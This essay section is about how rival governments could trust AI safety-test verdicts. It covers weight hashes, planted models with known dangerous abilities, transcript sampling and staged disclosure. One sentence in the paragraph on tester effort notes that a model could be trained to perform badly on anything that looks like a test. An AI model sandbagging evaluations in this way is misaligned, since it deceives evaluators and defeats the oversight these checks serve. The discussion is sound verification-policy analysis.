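### Why a rival might believe a verdict it can't check

But a bare verdict does little to convince someone who distrusts its source. If an American company announced that its secret model had passed, Beijing would have no reason to believe it. In the letter, White concedes much the same about METR's report, and METR is more independent than most testers a government could send.

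The objection is weaker when the rival's own people do the testing. If a Chinese team ran the test, Beijing could rely on that team's account instead of Anthropic's. It would still need to trust that the team had tested the right model with enough access and effort, and Washington would need the same confidence in CAISI. A short report from a joint test can therefore be more convincing to the tester's own government than to the public.

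The easiest part is assuring outsiders that the right model was tested. The developer could publish a hash of the weights before the test, and an enclave could confirm that the weights it ran had that hash. Once an open-weight model was released, anyone could compute its hash and compare. If the hashes differed, the developer would have to explain what it had changed. For a closed model, outsiders would need an attestation from the servers that customers use, which would demand a lot of the developer.

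It is harder to prove that the testers tried hard enough. The two sides could hide a model with a known dangerous ability among the models under test. If the testers reported that it was harmless, nobody should rely on their other verdicts. This check would expose weak elicitation, but a developer could still train the real model to perform badly on anything that looked like a test.

A rival could check a neutral tester's grading by sampling transcripts. The tester would publish a hash of every transcript on the day of the test, so that any later changes could be detected. After the model's release, when the transcripts were less sensitive, the rival would choose some at random and read them in a supervised room. If the tester had misgraded 100 of 1,000 transcripts, the rival could read a random 30, only 3% of the material, and have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that was misgraded.

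Later events can also show whether a verdict was right. If a Chinese developer's model passed in March and came out with open weights in April, American testers could repeat the work on their own machines within days. If the pass proved false, the developer would lose its credibility in every later round. This only works if there is a later round and the other side can roughly reproduce the original test's methods.

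A claim that a model passed needs more proof than an admission that it failed. A developer that admits failure is usually believable, because the admission may delay the release, though a government that wants its AI to deter an enemy might exaggerate what the model can do. For a pass, the agreement could require only the verdict by default, then the band the result falls in if the other side has a specific reason for doubt, and selected transcripts only if the band doesn't settle the matter. This would keep most details secret most of the time, but a rival could raise doubts just to see more, so each side should get only a few such requests a year.

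None of these later checks would help if the developer never releases the model. Nobody could repeat the test or compare the hash with a public copy, and the transcripts might stay sensitive for years. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is an early sign of this problem. A rival would have to accept a verdict mostly on trust or ask for a closer look, which the developer would have strong reason to refuse.
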